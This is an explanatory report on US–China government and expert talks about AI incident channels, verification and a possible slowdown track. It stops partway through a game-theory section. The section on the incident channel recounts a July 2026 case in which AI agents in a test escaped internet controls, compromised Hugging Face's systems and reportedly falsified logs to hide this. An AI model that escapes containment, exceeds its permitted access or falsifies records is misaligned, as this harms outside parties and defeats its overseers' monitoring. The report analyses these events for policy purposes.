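# US–China Government Talks on Verifying AI Development and the Case for a Slowdown Track

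## What verification and pacing mean

The United States and China, the world's two leading AI powers, opened an official dialogue about AI in 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the announcement, which followed the leaders' September summit. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's official name for all AI, so in these talks it does not mean a machine beyond human ability. The two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. As of early December 2026, no US–China agreement limits AI development or provides for verifying it.

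Some researchers and AI company employees want governments to also prepare for pacing and verification. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of some frontier AI development, and verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether another party keeps an agreement. A slowdown track would be a part of the talks that deals with the speed of development, but none exists yet.

### How developers make a frontier model, and what outsiders can see

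A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Developers train it by running a very large amount of data through a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which computers adjust repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Inference is the running of the finished model, whether to answer a question, write code or work as an agent that carries out a task of many steps on its own.

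Training and inference both need specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. This computing power is called compute, and a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, each of which is one FLOP. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector who knows how many chips of each kind a site holds can use the same method to calculate the largest training run the site could complete in a given time.

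Chips are also the part of the process that a foreign government has the best chance of observing. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and a handful of factories, mostly belonging to Taiwan's TSMC, make nearly all of them. The data centres that house the chips are large buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment. Ideas and code leave no such physical trace, since a researcher can memorize a new training method and a thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything. Advocates of AI treaties therefore often compare chips with fissile material, the scarce ingredient that nuclear inspectors track.

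The comparison is limited because the same chip can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next, and it looks the same from outside on both days. Researchers have also found ways to spread one training run over separate clusters of computers that exchange data only occasionally, which weakens the assumption that a big run needs one big building. Counting a country's chips shows how much computing it could do, but it is harder to determine what the chips were used for.

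### A hotline, a safety standard, a pace limit and a pause

Public debate about US–China cooperation on AI tends to run together four kinds of arrangement that would bind the parties in very different ways.

The incident channel is a hotline, which gives two governments a way to reach each other in an emergency but does not limit what either can build. So far it exists mostly on paper. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited Reuters reporting in mid-November that the channel was not yet operational and that communication was still largely by direct contact between senior officials.

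An incident in July 2026 illustrates what such a channel is for. According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they were trying to solve their test problems. OpenAI did not link its agents to the intrusion until 20 July.

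Hugging Face is a private company, and OpenAI could simply inform it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche warned of a worse case, in which agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would then assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

A safety standard sets conditions on how developers work, but a company that meets them may go as fast as it can. Six American technology companies have signed a voluntary accord of this type with the Trump administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the milestones the White House announced on 3 December. The companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal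 controls by 31 January 2027. None of these milestones concerns speed. A strict standard could still slow a company down if it required the company to stop training until it passed, so the line between a safety standard and a pace limit is a little blurred.

A pace limit restricts speed itself, at least for some activities. The most detailed recent policy proposal is an if-then rule from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. Analysts would first specify which kinds of AI-run research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A developer that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move staff and chips out of that research and into either spreading existing AI capabilities more widely or making further automation safer. IFP notes that AI paced in this way might still improve much faster than it does today.

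A full pause stops AI development. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. She uses "superintelligence" to mean AI beyond human ability.

Support for one of these arrangements is weak evidence of support for the others. President Trump has said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, yet his administration has agreed to a hotline with Beijing and to auditors at home. Beijing's agreement to an incident channel is likewise no evidence that it would accept a limit.

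### Verification, monitoring and enforcement

Unlike a hotline, a limit on the pace of AI development would probably need inspectors, because each rival would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Verifying the limit would involve three separate tasks.

Nuclear arms control shows how monitoring, verification and enforcement differ. For about two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Taking the X-ray was monitoring, which means collecting information. Deciding whether the image showed something the treaty prohibited was verification. If the Americans had found a banned missile, their government's response would have been enforcement, which is a political decision rather than a technical one.

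A state can spy on another without any agreement, but verification requires a rule to check the evidence against. The one understanding about AI conduct that Trump and Xi reached in November lacks a precise rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have yet to settle which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough. An intelligence service could therefore learn a great deal about the other side's command systems and still be unable to tell whether that side was complying.

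AI is hard to inspect even when the rule is clear. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) ranks it close to arms control in difficulty. The industry is enormous, the technology is complex, and those who hold the evidence have good reasons to hide it. Governments fear that a rival will find weaknesses in their systems, and companies fear losing the methods that keep them ahead. Harack proposes using computing techniques that let one party run an agreed test on its private data and show the other party only a trustworthy result. He thinks existing commercial versions are good enough for a start, though they were not designed to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

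### Why the speed of AI research became a matter for diplomats

Current concern about the pace of AI development comes mostly from the prospect of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. If each generation of models helps build the next one sooner, progress might accelerate sharply.

IFP divides this work into software engineering, which is writing the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, which is judging which experiments are worth trying. The evidence for fast improvement is better for engineering. On taste, IFP cites an Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, in which the company's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar budget of five to seven days. The gap is large, but it comes from one company testing its own models on one problem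 against two people.

Forecasts of full automation vary. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated 2028. A simple model by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, projects that more than 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. How much faster progress would then become is also uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarking suggests that its recent Mythos models started a steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP acknowledges that full automation might only sustain the current trend, for instance if data runs short or if skill in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, doesn't carry over to messier work.

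The reason to worry anyway is that people could lose both time to respond and oversight of the research. In IFP's most concerning scenario, jumps in capability as large as the one Mythos brought in hacking would come every week or even every day. Defenders would have little time to patch systems or prepare countermeasures before the next jump, and people would supervise less and less of the research. IFP presents these arguments as qualitative.

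Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that neither a company nor a country can safely slow down alone for long. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his view that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. By this reasoning, if the US slows by more than its lead, Chinese developers who have not slowed will overtake it. A longer slowdown would need China to slow as well, which makes it a matter for diplomats, and Washington would want proof that China had slowed. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

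### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". That day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, in *Pacing the Frontier*. A day later, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) put the count at more than 1,200, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324.

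A small minority of staff signed the letter, but they included a large share of the most senior people. Among them were Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduced a tally from the first evening that compared the number of signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was absent.

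According to the signatories, AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argue that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to back work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They took no position on whether anyone should use those tools yet.

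Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that AI might at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic supported the letter as consistent with its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. These endorsements deserve some weight because a limit would apply to both companies, but endorsing the letter was easy because its request puts no duty on any company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reported that OpenAI helped shape the letter's language, so OpenAI was not an independent judge of it.

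The signatories left open what "pace" means. They named no threshold and no body to decide when to act, and they mentioned neither China nor verification. Individual signatories went further in their own comments. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and his colleague Jason Wolfe called for building the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". A month later, OpenAI used the word more narrowly in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which called the intrusion a "warning shot" and referred to "pacing capabilities when needed" so that the company's own safeguards could keep up, something a single firm can do without a treaty.

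Critics disagree about whether the vagueness is a fault. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He argued that a casual reader will take it to mean agents that break out of a test, while many signatories mean the replacement of humanity by machines. thezvi agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible but thought this was right, because people could sign without agreeing on anything about the danger except the need to prepare. The wording plainly worked as a way to collect signatures, but it gives negotiators very little to work with. IFP found the request broad enough to cover many different policies and listed questions that any of them would have to answer, including which research activities to pace and how long policymakers would have to decide if capabilities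 keep growing exponentially.

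## The official dialogue and the expert talks around it

If Washington took up the letter's request with Beijing, it would probably start from the two governments' existing talks, which have been limited. The governments have held only one publicly known meeting solely about AI, in Geneva in 2024. Since then, AI has mostly come up at summits and in the meetings to prepare for them, where tariffs, Taiwan and Iran also take up time.

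### Geneva, Lima and the lapse of 2025

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, which included senior officials working on AI safety. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, supported by the science ministry, the economic planning agency and technology regulators.

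The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including chip export controls. Afterwards, Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". However, the two sides issued no joint statement and did not agree on any project.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wrote that the talks failed because the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese had sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former US official, called the meeting "shambolic" and said that neither side had done the diplomatic work of agreeing on the meeting's purpose beforehand.

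Both critics are American, and Beijing may have judged the meeting by a different standard. According to Geopolitechs, China saw the AI talks as a way to steady the whole US–China relationship, much as it had used climate talks, and for that purpose a polite meeting with no results has some value.

Six months later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first time the two countries' leaders had formally done so. The statement is narrow. It covers only who makes the final decision, so it would not prevent AI from distorting the information that person relies on. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that an AI early-warning system might give commanders a distorted or invented picture of an attack. It also mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report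 that nearly "started a war" between the two countries in the spring of 2026.

The official talks then lapsed. In the months after Geneva, the United States hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes his administration as cold towards reviving the dialogue. For most of the following year, the two governments' negotiations about AI were about chips.

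### From Beijing to Washington

According to the Geopolitechs article, Anthropic's Mythos model brought AI safety back onto the agenda. Mythos could find weaknesses in software and apparently turn them into working attacks, and American estimates put Chinese developers only six to twelve months behind. If Washington restricted access to such models and Beijing did not, criminals and terrorists could get the same capability from Chinese models. On 24 April 2026 a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May.

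The two governments described the result of that visit differently. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (CGTN, *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was hard to impose them while competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors" from getting hold of the most capable models.

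Chinese state media took a harder line before the next round. On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published two conditions for "substantive" talks. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the United States would first have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The second condition was a clear distinction between genuine security threats and lesser matters.

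The United States has no general federal law on AI, so it could hardly have met the first condition. Officials still met three weeks later. Either the conditions were a bargaining position or Beijing did not regard the September talks as substantive. An affiliated account is also a less reliable guide to policy than the Foreign Ministry.

That meeting was in New York on 20 September, at the offices of JPMorgan Chase. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' economic talks, discussed a channel for AI concerns. Bessent said the aim was "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The risks they discussed included agents that escape control and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

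In July Hass said the two sides should agree on an agenda before meeting. But Mint's *AI Is the real drama of the Trump-Xi talks* cited consultants who said that, days before the Washington summit, officials had not settled on an AI agenda or decided who should attend.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the matching texts that the two governments issued from the summit of 24 September. Each announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The sentences are so alike that officials must have negotiated them. The White House used Trump's term "super intelligence" and reported that both leaders had agreed to the term, while the English version of the Chinese text kept "AI". The Americans promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November.

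Beijing went further in its summary of the leaders' meeting, which included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication between their militaries. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the Chinese statement was one page long and light on details. The memorandum covers military crises in general, though officers might well turn to it first if an AI-guided weapon goes astray.

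### Shenzhen and the preparations for Miami

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the non-profit National Committee on US-China Relations. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Singer had made a similar recommendation in May, arguing that testing was the best place to begin. He saw more to talk about than in 2024, because Chinese researchers had started to take extreme risks seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab had run its own tests for these risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought its results were similar to his company's.

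Singer also wanted limits on what the experts share. Each side could explain how it organises a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data, or any specialist biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of that year's APEC summit. In Bessent's account, humans should always be involved in military decisions. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, did not mention the military. In its version, as Global Times (2026) relayed it, Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which could apply to civilian as well as military AI.

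The Chinese account also included promises of greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Washington had not yet published its own account a day after the meeting, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place in any other form. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had taken the phrase to mean the leaders' own meeting, which lasted about an hour and also covered farm exports, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz. Neither Global Times nor The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentioned a separate session of AI officials. By contrast, the Board of Trade, which the leaders agreed on in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November and already has a working group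 on agriculture.

Nothing published by early December suggests that the incident channel has started operating. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times wrote that the two sides had "agreed in principle to explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation were still unclear. That commitment is weaker than the one in the September texts, in which they agreed to establish a mechanism.

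Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss AI safety at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" before then, but she was talking about stopping further American chip controls. The summit could easily produce little more than a sentence on AI safety.

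### What the agreements commit anyone to

Everything the two governments have agreed on so far is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes misunderstandings less likely but leaves each side free to build what it likes. War on the Rocks reaches this conclusion about the September agreements, and it also applies to the exchange on testing methods that Bessent expects and to the planned military memorandum.

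The statements on human control come closest to setting a limit, because they concern what armed forces may do with AI. But nobody checks whether they are followed, and they do not affect how fast AI develops.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US–China relationship can accommodate, according to VOA. He argues that China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution is a little more hopeful, since she thinks even a modest agreement could give later ones something to build on. An article in War on the Rocks says such measures have some value but warns that negotiating them can become an end in itself.

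### How the incident channel would work

Suppose that an American company's AI agent escapes its developers' control during a test and shuts down a hospital in China. Something is missing at almost every step of the response. The company has to notice and tell the US government. American officials have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, then call an office in Beijing whose staff can understand the report. That office has to find the hospital and check the story, or refer the matter to more senior officials if it looks like an attack.

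The two governments have not said what would trigger a call. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the September announcement, noted that the White House had not defined which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as the hospital case. Triolo's threshold would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion if the victim had been Chinese, but Chan's might not have, because no hospital or power station stopped working. A low threshold would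 produce many calls, some of them embarrassing, while a high one might delay a call until the damage was done.

Sisson added that the channel should cover deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents. She said both leaders should hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems.

Neither government has named an office to run the channel, an omission that Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) noted in the White House document. Triolo suggested placing dedicated technical staff in existing AI safety institutions. The obvious American candidate is CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* gives its annual budget as $15 million, against almost $90 million for the British AI Security Institute. American developers released 59 notable models in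 2025, compared with one from British developers.

China's government, by contrast, has broad power over technology companies but no central AI safety body comparable to CAISSI, according to Lee and Hedlin. The Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the planning agency and the science ministry share oversight, and some agencies lack technical skill. Many people with that skill work at research institutes that have no authority to demand access to a company's best models or internal records. An American official with an urgent warning might not know which body to call.

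The most basic gap is that governments may not hear about incidents at all. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require them to tell a regulator. The administration's new "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways for companies to report incidents, but it isn't a regulator, so another body would have to make its recommendations binding.

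Lee and Hedlin want Washington to require testing of frontier models and to give outside auditors a duty to report. An industry body or a government agency would choose and pay the auditors so they wouldn't depend on the company they audit. For China, Lee and Hedlin suggest that the Cyberspace Administration decide what companies must report and that technical bodies develop the tests.

A reporting duty helps only if the company knows what its systems have done, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the target had been a Chinese company and Beijing had called on the second day, American officials would have had no explanation. According to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Officials on both sides would want to see those logs.

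Open-weight models are harder still, because developers can see much less of how people use a model after publishing its weights for anyone to download. An incident might involve a Chinese model, a user in a third country and an American victim, with no company in a position to report it.

Even with all of this in place, each government would have to decide how much to reveal. A useful warning describes what an AI system did and how it got in, so a rival can learn from it something about what American or Chinese models can do and which defences failed. Trump said after the September summit that he was "not looking to open it up". Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

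These gaps would also matter for a slowdown track. A government that cannot find out about a dangerous accident at one of its own companies would struggle to assure a rival that the same company had slowed down. Reporting duties written for the hotline would be a first step towards the evidence needed for verification.

### What happened to earlier hotlines

The United States and China already have emergency lines, including a hotline between the two capitals and a Defense Telephone Link between the militaries. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argued for a dedicated line because the existing ones fall short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. A Lawfare article left open whether an AI hotline should be separate or build on the existing ones. In one of its examples, an American drone malfunctions in the South China Sea and loses contact with the rest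 of its swarm. Washington would want to tell the Chinese military that the drone's actions were unintended.

Better equipment would not help if one side refused to talk, as China has done before. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several military dialogues and suspended talks on climate change. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's Chinese counterpart declined his request for a call. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military dialogue only when they met in California that November.

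In both cases Beijing withheld contact when it was angry, which was also when Washington most wanted to talk. The same problem would arise if an AI incident occurred during a crisis over Taiwan, and it would be especially dangerous then because each side would already be expecting an attack.

The Soviet precedent is more encouraging. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices inside each government, and in 2013 they extended the centers' work to cyber incidents. Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The arrangement lasted through years of very bad relations and, unlike the AI channel, had a known office at each end. But voluntary measures are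 easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces as called for by the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement.

### The unofficial talks

While the official dialogue lapsed, private experts kept meeting. Diplomats call such meetings Track II talks, and talks between governments Track I. Universities and think tanks usually run Track II talks, and many of the participants are former officials.

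The expert talks are hard to count because many are private, but several have lasted for years. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, dates the centre's dialogue with Brookings on AI and national security to October 2019. The National Committee on US-China Relations runs several others. One of them, on the digital economy, met for the eighth time in October 2025, in Beijing. Former officials, academics and people from industry talked off the record for four days, and the hosts then published the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

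The best-documented example of such talks influencing policy comes from the breakdown of 2022. Sarah Beran was then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she recalled that her side used Track II meetings to suggest how military talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. Officials then took those ideas into formal channels and negotiated the resumption.

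Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, believes that the Lima statement on nuclear weapons "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at this unofficial level. He has an interest in thinking so, but the timing is consistent with his view, since the Brookings–Tsinghua talks had been running for five years when the leaders made their statement.

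Governments find the arrangement convenient because they can deny it. R. David Edelman, who used to work in government and takes part in the Brookings dialogue, explained that experts can explore where policies might overlap, and officials can then take some of the ideas or walk away. Officials rarely have time to work through a subject at such length.

The arrangement also depends on government officials wanting the ideas. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration engages less with Track II than its predecessors did. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank that hosts such meetings, said the meetings can "buy time" and prepare the ground but cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

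Chinese and American experts have often worried about different things in their talks on AI. Geopolitechs, whose author has attended some of these meetings, reports that Chinese participants mostly raise practical matters such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. The Americans want to discuss catastrophic risks and whether future agents might deceive people or escape control. Chinese experts also ask why a country without a basic federal law on AI should lead a discussion of safety, much as Yuyuantantian did in August. The gap may be narrowing. Shanahan has noticed a shift on the Chinese side as the risks become clearer, and Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy and joined several meetings in China in the summer of 2026, heard "a sense of shared vulnerability".

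American participants have proposed cooperation on red-teaming, testing for biological risks and managing AI agents' permissions. Some have also suggested that both countries build an emergency off switch into their frontier systems.

Verification has also come up, and Chinese experts have been wary of it. Checking a frontier model thoroughly could require access to its weights, training data and code. Some of these experts fear that a joint evaluation would become a way to spy on Chinese companies, and Geopolitechs expects Beijing to treat inspection that deep as a red line. The same article concedes that a promise without any such access would be hard to verify.

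## The case for a slowdown track and the case against it

Most supporters of a slowdown track want the United States and China to work out how they could slow AI development, but are not asking them to slow it now. Their argument has four premises. AI that people cannot control would harm both countries. Neither will slow down for long on its own, because the other might overtake it. Each might accept a limit if it could check that the other was keeping it. The tools for checking will take years to build. If these premises are right, governments that wait until they agree on the need to slow down will then have no way to do it, so they should start talking beforehand.

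Each premise has its critics, including some who want a slowdown themselves.

### Whether the danger is shared

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that Beijing has its own reasons to talk. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country would threaten that. The party probably believes it has its own developers under control, and worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. If so, Beijing should want to know how Washington plans to prevent this, and it can ask without trusting or liking the Americans.

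Some Chinese statements fit this account. In a speech launching the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) mentions an article in which the head of the Ministry of State Security said China should speed up work on a system for managing AI's security risks. But Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, warned in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026 that words such as "controllable" can refer to protecting users or to protecting domestic technology from foreigners. The two governments may therefore be worried about different things.

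American officials have also expressed doubt. According to the Egyptian site Elbalad News (2026), Trump called the warnings that AI endangers humanity a "hoax", and Bessent told Axios that they were overblown and unhelpful. Yet Bessent had discussed uncontrolled AI agents with the Chinese. Both governments seem to accept that AI could cause serious accidents, but neither has said the danger is great enough to justify slowing down.

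### How far one country could slow down alone

*America First*, an essay prompted by the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, questions whether the United States needs China's cooperation to set the pace of AI development. If American companies are the only ones that can build a frontier model, the United States might be able to set that pace alone.

IFP estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months in model capabilities and has about ten times as much computing power. A lead of that size would allow a short unilateral slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after the incidents of July 2026 and had largely restarted by September, according to the Center for American Progress. A unilateral slowdown of a year or more would require a longer lead. IFP thinks tighter export controls and other measures could extend the lead to over two years in the best case,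 but notes that a single theft of model weights could eliminate it.

So the premise is sound for long slowdowns but weak for short ones. This helps advocates of a slowdown track, since a few months of unilateral restraint could give negotiators some time, though not enough for engineers to invent new inspection methods.

### Whether the tools really take years

IFP calls verification technology immature and says that, by some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on it. Most of the promising methods have no working prototype yet.

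AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* disputes that this is an obstacle. Inspectors could work alongside staff at AI companies and data centres, question them about their projects and examine the machines by hand, as inspectors do at nuclear power plants and banks. Hiding a forbidden training run would then be extremely difficult.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because IFP also believes that governments could reach a reliable agreement today, though only with intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. It worries that without better tools "pacing" will become a euphemism for pausing, because inspectors could more easily confirm that a data centre was off than that it was doing only permitted work. Chinese experts already suspect that deep inspection would be a cover for spying, and American companies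 are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors either. The premise should therefore be narrowed to say that crude checks are available now, but checks that both governments might tolerate could take years.

### How checking changes the choice

A simple game shows why verification matters so much. Suppose each government chooses between restraint and racing, and each outcome has a score for how good it is for that government. Each scores 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it leads alone and scores 4, while the other falls behind and scores 0. These numbers are illustrative, and the table lists the American score first.

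| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States scores higher by racing whether China holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). China faces the same choice, so both race and score 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it whatever the other did.

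Checks help by making it risky to cheat. Let *d* be the probability that the other side detects a secret race, and suppose that both countries then race openly. A cheat scores 4 if nobody notices and 1 otherwise, which gives an expected score of

4(1 − *d*) + 1 × *d* = 4 − 3*d*.

Keeping the agreement scores 3, so a country does better by complying when *d*, the chance that inspectors detect a violation, is greater than 1/3. Inspectors could miss six violations in ten and still deter cheating.

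Deterring cheating requires a much higher chance of detection if a secret lead is worth more. If the lead is worth 10 instead of 4, the cheat expects 10 − 9*d*, so *d* must exceed 7/9, or about 78%. For a lead worth *L*, the threshold is (*L* − 3)/(*L* − 1), which approaches 100% as *L* grows. People who think that the first country to automate AI research will dominate the world should therefore demand almost perfect verification.

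Late detection and false alarms both raise the threshold. The calculation assumes that the cheat gains nothing before the other side finds out. If the cheat keeps a head start and scores 2 instead of 1, *d* must exceed 1/2 even in the original game. Late detection is a serious problem if capabilities jump every week, as in IFP's worst case. False alarms make honesty less attractive. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country one time in ten and the agreement then collapses, honesty is worth only 2.8 and *d* must exceed 0.4.

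### When the leader is also in danger

So far each government has ranked leading alone highest. Someone who expects advanced AI to escape its developers' control would score that outcome lower, because the leader would suffer too. Suppose leading alone scores 2 and the other scores stay the same.

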